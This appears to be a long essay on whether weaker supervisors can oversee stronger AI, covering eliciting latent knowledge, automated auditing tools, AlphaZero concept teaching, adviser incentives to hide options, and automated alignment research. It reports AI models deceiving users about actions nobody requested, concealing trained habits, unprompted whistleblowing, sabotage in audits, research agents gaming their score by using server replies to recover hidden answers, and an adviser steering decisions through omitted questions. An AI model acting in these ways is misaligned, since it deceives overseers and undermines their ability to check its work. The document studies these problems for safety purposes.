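The engineer could ask the model what important fact she is missing. The difficulty is training the model to answer honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines an easier version of this problem, in which people already know what to ask.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given plan. People watch the forecast and approve plans that leave the diamond in place, but many plans are too complicated for them to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and still produce a reassuring video. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train another part of the AI,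 the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. An honest answer would let people reject the plan even if they did not understand how the trick worked.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do well at this. The "direct translator" reports what the predictor represents as true. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If people label 1,000 simple cases correctly, both reporters match every label, so their scores don't show which one is honest. If people mislabel ten of the cases, the direct translator matches 990 labels, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 1,000. When a complicated plan replaces the diamond with a fake, the human simulator reports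 that the diamond is safe.

One way to tell the two apart is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the correct labels. In the report's example, there are 100 security holes that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. She could have understood number 9, but she didn't think to check it. A reporter that imitates her gives the wrong answer, so training now penalizes it. However, a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 would match the labels again, and it would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

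AI assistants could teach the operator more physics before the exercise. Christiano and colleagues answer that acquiring knowledge by training a network may take fewer resources than any process that also explains the knowledge to people. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can explain why. Some attacks could therefore remain beyond what the assistants can explain with comparable resources. Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could also fail if the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers a person would find plausible.

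These worst-case arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would actually produce.

The engineer's question, "What am I missing?", is harder to train for than the one about the diamond. People can label the simple vault cases, but to label answers to the engineer's question they would have to know what they were missing. A trainer could hide a known fact from them and reward the model for mentioning it. This would teach the model to raise facts that somebody already knows, but the model might not raise any others. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical model that says whatever the questioner is most likely to believe. When the questioner asks for an important insight, he is delighted to be told that his "outgroup", the people he dislikes,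 cause all problems.

Asking a model directly does sometimes work. Anthropic researchers trained Llama models to have secret habits and tested how often the models disclosed them. Models that learned the habit from example conversations disclosed it on about 9% of the test prompts, compared with about 51% for those that learned it from written documents. Further training against disclosure reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively. If a model doesn't disclose a habit, that is therefore weak evidence that it has none, especially if its training discouraged disclosure.

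### Letting models write the tests

Developers already use models to look for problems in other models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for this. A person writes a short "seed instruction" for a scenario, such as a hospital whose managers shut down any AI system that recommends expensive treatments. An auditor model then invents the patient files, plays the staff and talks to the model under test. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as whether the tested model deceived the user. The first release tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more instructions.

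The best example of a finding that probably nobody had thought to look for came from an earlier auditing agent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that two copies of Claude Opus 4 very often begin to express spiritual bliss when they talk to each other for long enough. The agent discovered this while holding hundreds of exploratory conversations in parallel.

In other cases, the audit produced a clue and people worked out what it meant. Researchers using Petri saw models try to report wrongdoing by fictional companies they worked for, a behaviour that earlier audits had also found. The researchers suspected the models were acting out a story, so they wrote scenarios in which the company did nothing wrong. Some models still tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. In the 2026 tests, Grok 4 scored high for deceiving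 users. When Anthropic researchers read the transcripts, they found it often took actions nobody had asked for and misrepresented them when questioned. *Gram* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, looked for sabotage in 17 simulated settings and found misbehaviour in about 2% to 3% of runs. The researchers traced many of these cases to "overeagerness", taking a role or goal too far.

People still supply most of the starting ideas. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions from scratch, but good at varying a person's idea. Models have improved a lot since then, but *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' current documentation for the Petri tool, still describes scenarios that begin with the user's seed instructions. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's audits, reports 2,300 sessions per model based on about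 1,150 handwritten descriptions. One way to rely less on such lists is to ask how two models differ. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that searches for differences in behaviour and then checks them, so nobody has to guess in advance what has changed.

Anthropic now relies heavily on these audits. It has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it cited its automated audit when it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date. In separate work on automated alignment research, Anthropic used Petri as one of the tests it withheld from the AI researcher. It acknowledged in that work that Petri is only a proxy for real misbehaviour, and that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to exist.

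### Teaching a missing concept

Naming a danger does not help a supervisor who lacks the concept needed to understand it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people chess concepts that AlphaZero had developed by itself.

The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero by finding patterns in its internal activations that accounted for a whole plan, or sequence of moves. They represented each pattern as a list of numbers and used an optimization method that favoured lists with few non-zero entries. They kept a concept only if it contained something found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI system that did not know the concept could learn it from examples. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

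Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, tried to find the best moves in chess positions based on concepts from AlphaZero. Each worked through three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. They then saw the moves AlphaZero chose in those positions and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.

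| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Based on the percentages Schut and colleagues report, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson to 24 after it. All four had the lesson, so we can't tell how much they would have improved just by getting used to this kind of puzzle. The second set of positions may also have been easier. "Correct" meant choosing AlphaZero's move, and the players often mentioned that move in their notes but played something else. One grandmaster found the right move before the lesson and missed a related one afterwards.

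In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where it provoked a pawn advance, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left the enemy king weaker, which made it worthwhile to give up the queen several moves later. Grandmasters already know about provoking pawns and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined these ideas in a way that went against the usual principles. Schut and colleagues think many of the new concepts are of this kind. Combining known ideas in a new way is a smaller step than going from circular motion to force.

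The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and chess positions are relatively easy to check. A supervisor who is further behind the model would probably learn less from a few examples, and outside chess she might be unable to confirm that what she learned was correct. Still, the study is limited evidence that a person can learn an idea from a machine without being able to ask for it.

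### Control over the list of questions

If a supervisor relies on a model for ideas about what to ask, the model gains some control over what she considers. The main objection to taking its advice goes like this:

1. The supervisor can investigate only some of the questions that bear on her decision.
2. Different selections of questions can lead her to different decisions, even if every answer is true.
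3. She can check whether a suggested question is relevant, but not which relevant questions the model left out.
4. So a model that selects her questions can steer her decision without telling her anything false.

Anyone with a budget will accept the first premise. To illustrate the second, suppose the engineer is comparing two water treatments, six tests matter equally, and each treatment would do better on three of them. She can afford only three tests and will choose whichever treatment wins more of them. Of the 20 ways to pick three tests, ten favor each treatment. An adviser that can predict the results can therefore determine which treatment she chooses, and every test it recommends will look sensible.

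This can also happen by accident. In Petri's whistleblowing tests, Anthropic researchers wanted to see whether a model would report wrongdoing unprompted. Sometimes the auditor nudged it with questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the test measured whether the model would act on a hint. The researchers could correct this because they were reading the transcripts and knew what they had meant to test. Anthropic later found the opposite effect after it made the scenarios more realistic. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities for bad behaviour had become less obvious and some models missed them.

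The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Missing questions are like security holes in that the engineer can usually confirm one once somebody points it out, but has no short proof that none remain. She may spot a gap if the items follow a pattern she knows. For example, if the model suggests testing the water in spring, summer and autumn, she will ask about winter. But if it leaves out by-products, a list about bacteria and clarity will still look complete to her.

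The conclusion is that a model could steer her. Whether it would depends on what it gains from leaving things out.

### When an adviser gains by hiding options

*Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) analyses a similar problem in economics. A principal delegates a choice to an agent who knows more than she does about how well each option will perform, and who also knows of options she has never heard of. The agent decides which options to reveal, as Auster and Pavoni explained in a 2021 version. *Optimal Delegation and Limited Awareness, with an Application to Financial Intermediation* (Pavoni and Auster, 2018) presents the problem as one between an investor and a financial intermediary.

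A simplified example shows how hiding options can be beneficial. Four funds have risk ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 75. The investor's ideal rating is 20 in a weak market and 60 in a strong one. The two markets are equally likely, and only her adviser knows which is coming. He earns more from risky funds, so his ideal ratings are 15 points higher, at 35 and 75. Each loses one unit for every point between the chosen fund's rating and their own ideal.

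If she knows about all four funds, she tells him to choose between 20 and 60. In a weak market he picks 20, which is closer to his ideal than 60, and in a strong market he picks 60. She loses nothing, and he loses 15 in either market.

Now suppose he mentions only the funds rated 40 and 75. If she allows both, he picks 40 in a weak market and 75 in a strong one, so she loses 20 or 15, an average of 17.5. If she allows only the fund rated 40, she loses 20 in either market. So she allows both, and his average loss drops from 15 to 2.5.

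When she knew about all the funds, she could forbid the riskiest one without losing anything, because she had a better substitute. With only two funds on the list, she would lose 2.5 by forbidding it. In Auster and Pavoni's model, hiding options increases the principal's loss from restricting the agent, so she leaves him more freedom. An adviser who shared the investor's ideals would have no reason to hide anything. Hiding funds would also fail if she noticed the gap between 40 and 75 and asked for something in the middle.

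Training can give a language model an incentive similar to a commission. Suppose a model is rewarded whenever the engineer approves its design. Raising a question about by-products might lead her to reject the design, so training favours leaving the question out. Training would favour raising the question if the reward depended instead on people's kidney health five years later, but few developers can wait that long.

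Limited awareness does not always hurt the principal. Auster and Pavoni also show that she can let the agent later propose an action she could not have described when they made their agreement. She can draw only a rough conclusion from his proposal, so she accepts many such proposals, which benefits both of them. A supervisor might likewise let a model suggest new questions after the work has started, though she would still be relying on it to suggest the right ones.

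### Whether more advisers would help

The engineer could ask several models and combine their lists. An omission then stays hidden only if every model makes it. If each of five models independently misses a given question 30% of the time, all five will miss it about 0.24% of the time. Since an omission is easy to prove, one model that raises the question may be enough to expose the omission.

The advisers may not be independent, though. Suppose that in one case out of ten, the question depends on something missing from the text that all the models learned from. Then all of them will miss the question in at least 10% of cases, however many models the supervisor consults. In the first Petri study, five models judged transcripts, and GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did. The two Claude judges' scores agreed more closely than any other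 pair's. This evidence is about judging transcripts, but advisers from one family could easily share blind spots when suggesting questions too.

Separating the adviser from the developer removes one reason for bias. In 2025 Anthropic used its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as well as its own, and found concerning behaviour in models from both companies. In May 2026, Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic had transferred development of its test tool Petri to an independent nonprofit. A nonprofit has less reason to overlook an awkward question about a particular company's model. But if it uses the same few models as auditors, it will still miss whatever they all miss.

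More advisers also produce longer lists. If the engineer rewards each one for raising questions that the others missed, she may end up with 500 relevant questions and enough money to investigate 20. Somebody has to rank them, and whoever does has as much power as the original adviser. She could investigate some at random, which would make the ranking harder to exploit, but an adviser could still fill the list with harmless questions.

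A supervisor can plant problems to estimate how often an adviser fails to report them. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Another won 42% of the time in a game where it had to uncover a model's hidden goal. One of the implanted habits seems to have spread to the agent that was looking for it. In a later test by Anthropic, a person working with an auditing agent correctly separated three models trained to sabotage from two harmless ones, but the sabotaging models did not try to hide what they were doing. All these tests use problems that somebody thought to plant, so an adviser could miss a far larger share of the problems nobody has thought of.

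Reading concepts out of a model's activations avoids asking the model to choose what to reveal. Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and showed the concepts to grandmasters. But their method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activations. It also leaves the choice of what the supervisor learns to the researchers, who had to decide which patterns were new and teachable.

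A biased adviser that suggests nineteen good questions and hides the twentieth may still leave the engineer better informed than she would have been alone. But the advice becomes dangerous if good answers to those nineteen persuade her to approve a treatment she would otherwise have held back for further tests.

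## Who chooses the problem and the measure in automated research

Knowing what to ask matters more as AI agents take over finding answers. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic twice gave agents an alignment problem and left them to work on it for days. The agents came up with methods, ran experiments and outscored human researchers. Both times, people had chosen the problem and built the measure of success before the agents started.

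### Nine agents and one score

The first project, in April, was about weak-to-strong generalization itself. Wen and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters as the weak supervisor and one with four billion as the strong model. The models judged which of two chat responses was better. The goal was to raise PGR, the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23.

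Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over the work. Each had its own workspace and access to a shared forum, a store of code and a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces but did not prescribe any steps. A typical agent proposed a method, tested it in a small experiment, trained a model, submitted the predictions and shared its findings with the others. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

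The agents had more time than the researchers. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the code for the researchers' methods. Still, they succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. One method finds, for each training example, the examples whose internal representations in the strong model are most similar. If most of these have the opposite label, the method treats the original example's label as suspect. It combines this signal with three others, trains on the best half of the examples and reaches a PGR of 0.75.

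Wen and colleagues could follow all the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's view that judging research is easier than producing it, at least when the judges have a score and know what it is supposed to measure.

### Where the variety came from

The researchers had given each of the nine agents a deliberately vague hint, such as to look inside the model or to give some training examples more weight than others. To find out whether the hints mattered, they ran a second team of nine without them. The second team improved more slowly and ended with a lower score, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the second team's result was almost triple the human one.

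Without hints, the agents soon crowded into a few kinds of method. The researchers measured this by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They then calculated the entropy of the team's ideas at each point:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{11} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of agents working on family $k$, and families with no agents add nothing. If nine agents work on nine different families, $H$ is about 3.2 bits. If seven of them switch to self-training and the other two stay put, $H$ falls to about 1 bit. Entropy fell quickly in the team without hints but stayed higher in the team with them.

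In trial runs, the agents did much worse when they worked from a large pool of specific proposals that Claude had written before any experiments began. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many proposals that sounded reasonable did not work.

Wen and colleagues wonder whether automated research needs "research taste", an instinct for which ideas will succeed, or just enough variety. Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor taste by running many cheap experiments. In this study, however, people supplied the variety. Their nine short hints seem to have made a large difference, although some of it may have been luck because each condition had only one team. A supervisor who did not know the field would have struggled to write those hints.

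The argument also works only for choosing methods. An agent can try a thousand methods and rank them by score, but nobody has a score for whether a problem is worth solving.

### High scores that solved the wrong problem

The agents also found ways to raise the score without doing what the researchers wanted. On maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. When asked to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran it. Some kept the luckiest of many training runs, and some used the server's replies to work out hidden answers. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but when they blocked some tricks, the agents found others.

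Ignoring a bad supervisor is a sensible way to answer maths questions, but it counted as cheating because the researchers wanted to learn how a weak supervisor can train a strong model. They had stated the task wrongly, since a high PGR did not guarantee that anyone had learned this.

The honest methods did not always work elsewhere. The best one, developed on chat responses, reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. Another reached 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse. The researchers also tried a method in Anthropic's production training, on Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the study its PGR was 0.78, well below the best. The researchers tried only this method in production, with a crude way of reading the model's preferences, so the others might do better.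 But the researchers acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Their task was outcome-gradable, meaning a measure fixed in advance could score the result. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are less tidy. Since an evaluation defines what counts as success, designing one is a large part of posing a task. If Wen and colleagues are right about the bottleneck, automation will make the ability to pose tasks more valuable.

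Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help train agents for vaguer work, such as deciding the scope of a research project. For that training, a weak supervisor would have to label some proposed projects as better than others. In the April study, the researchers chose a supervisor that did better than chance on the task. Nobody knows whether a person who cannot think of good projects would do better than chance at recognizing them.

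### Ten failures chosen by people

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger project, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

The researchers chose the ten failures because each was widely studied and could plausibly occur in a released model. For each failure, they selected three to five sets of test questions for the agents to improve on and kept another set hidden. Most of the sets came from public benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the answer key was right and that the test brought out the behaviour. Each agent then received a definition of the failure,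 the names of the benchmarks and a hint about how to improve each score.

For each benchmark $b$, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the agent's method closed:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

They combined these values with a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ values and takes the $n$th root. Suppose one method closes 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third, while another closes 50% on all three. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 60% to 50%, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore cannot succeed by ignoring a benchmark.

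The best methods closed from 26% of the distance for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on the hidden benchmark, and the agents' methods usually did well under the auditing tool Petri. When the researchers let agents optimize only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over, so the agents' success depended partly on the range of tests people had assembled.

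The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

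Human suggestions about where to start did not help, unlike in April. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that did not, and giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either. The agents still converged, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy relied on one published technique. The suggestions probably made no difference because every run also began with a survey of earlier research, which gave all the agents human ideas to draw on. The researchers say that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help. An agent can find promising directions in the literature for a well-studied failure, but it would find much less about a problem nobody had written about.

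The choice of measures also affected which harms the researchers could detect. They rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods passed because each drop was within the margin of error. According to the appendix, the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged, whereas Anthropic wrote in its summary that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities". The researchers would not have measured harm to any ability outside the three tests.

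In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on a Petri audit, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, but the audit looked for the same ten failures.

When a failure has no benchmark, agents have no score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training a model to forecast such failures. The forecaster would learn about one generation of AI models and predict which failures people would find in the next. Failures already found in past generations would serve as the correct answers in training. With a good forecaster, a developer could test for a failure before anyone had seen it. However, the training could use only failures that somebody eventually noticed, a limit similar to that of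 Dalcy's test with historical discoveries.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers also have to choose a direction many times within a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, tests whether models can make these smaller choices. Anthropic picked 129 moments from sessions between January and March in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each, the researcher took an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. Several Claude models read the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

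Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The improvement is evidence that newer models make better choices in this situation, but Anthropic had selected moments when the person chose badly. In a footnote, it reports a second test on 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

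How often a model would win over a whole project depends on how common detours are. If one moment in ten is a detour and the rest are good moves, a model that wins 64% of the detours and 20% of the good moves would win about 24% overall. It would win more than half only if over two thirds of the moments were detours. This calculation is rough, because many real choices are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Also, nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out.

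In all these sessions, a person had already decided what to investigate. A model that can suggest a better way to find the cause of a crash may still be unable to identify which of a company's unexamined problems deserves attention. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, writing that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose.

### What the laboratories say about who directs research

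Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out figures that the company wants the public to be able to follow. One is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI on which AI "leads" if it can complete most of a task from start to finish under human supervision, beginning with a high-level prompt that somebody still has to write. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a model at the top level of the scale would also identify the problem and decide what work to do, and Anthropic found no work at that level. The share of work that Claude leads could therefore reach 100% while people chose every problem.

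OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says, "People still set our research priorities," and adds that people judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced by type of work and found that a minimal share was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about the agents' influence on research priorities, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. An agent could suggest a project in one sentence that keeps a team busy for months. OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

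The companies took these measurements themselves, and outsiders can check little of the evidence. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

 

METR's staff saw internal data and interviewed researchers, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

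The figures cover only who chooses problems now, not how well a model would choose if people let it or whether a less capable supervisor could tell its good choices from its bad ones.

### An experiment that would test the gap

An experiment could measure both. The design below is a sketch, not taken from any published study, and all its numbers are invented. The field is drinking water safety, and a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor.

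1. A panel of specialists lists 40 problems that a city should investigate before it adopts a new water treatment, with a success condition for each. The panel keeps the list secret.
2. A weak model, a strong model and a second group of specialists receive the same short brief, which mentions none of the 40 problems. Each writes 50 problems.
3. Judges who do not know who wrote what compare these problems with the list. A problem matches a listed one only if solving it would also solve the listed one.
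4. The panel rates the problems that match nothing on the list as valuable or worthless, again without knowing who wrote them.
5. The weak model reads the strong model's problems that it had not thought of itself, in random order, and decides which ones deserve investigation.

The limit of 50 problems stops a model from covering the list by writing a million. The matching rule excludes questions such as "Is the water safe?", which are too broad to identify a particular danger.

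Suppose the results of the third step are as follows:

| Who wrote the problems | Listed problems covered (invented) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Strong model | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Second group of specialists | 28 of 40 | 70% |

The second group shows how much specialists agree, so 70% is a fairer target than 100%. Compared with the weak model, the strong model covers 12 more problems and the specialists cover 18 more, so the strong model closes two thirds of the gap. This fraction resembles PGR, but it measures the ability to pose problems rather than answer them.

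Now suppose that the weak model also thought of 9 of the strong model's 22 matching problems. The other 13 are new to it. The strong model's remaining 28 problems match nothing on the list and are also new to the weak model, and the panel rates 7 of them valuable and 21 worthless. The weak model therefore has 41 additions to judge, of which 20 are valuable. Its verdicts might look like either row of this table:

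| Invented outcome | Valuable additions accepted | Worthless additions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The weak model can tell them apart | 16 of 20 | 4 of 21 |
| The weak model cannot tell them apart | 12 of 20 | 12 of 21 |

In the first case, the weak model accepts 19% of the worthless problems and rejects 20% of the valuable ones. It could not have written these problems, but it can recognize most of the valuable ones, so a supervisor like it would gain a lot from an adviser. In the second case, it accepts 24 problems, 12 of them valuable, so the supervisor would spend half her budget for new problems on worthless ones. Picking 24 at random would also give about 12 valuable problems.

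Coverage alone could hide the difference, so the experimenter also has to count the worthless problems. If 10 of the accepted problems in the first case are on the panel's list, the weak model's coverage rises from 25% to 50%. If 8 are on the list in the second case, it rises to 45%, which looks nearly as good.

One field would not be enough, because with only 41 additions, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points between the two acceptance rates could easily be due to chance. Ten fields of the same size would lower that threshold to about 10 points, if the judgments were independent.

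The experimenter could also repeat the last step, giving the weak model a short argument from the strong model in favour of each problem. If the weak model then accepts more valuable problems and fewer worthless ones, the arguments are informing it. If it accepts more of both, they may only be persuading it.

The panel is the weakest part of the design. It can list only problems that specialists have thought of, and it might rate the strong model's best problem worthless because nobody on the panel understands it. It might also favour its own view of the field, a bias that Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged in their own judges. One partial remedy is to investigate a random sample of the problems the panel rejected and see whether any result would change the city's decision. This would be slow, as testing ideas was for the researchers in the Stanford study.

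The strong model may also have read similar lists during training, so high coverage may partly reflect memory. A treatment introduced after the model's training cutoff would make a better test. A small language model may miss different problems than a person would, so the experimenter should repeat the last step with engineers from other fields as the supervisors.
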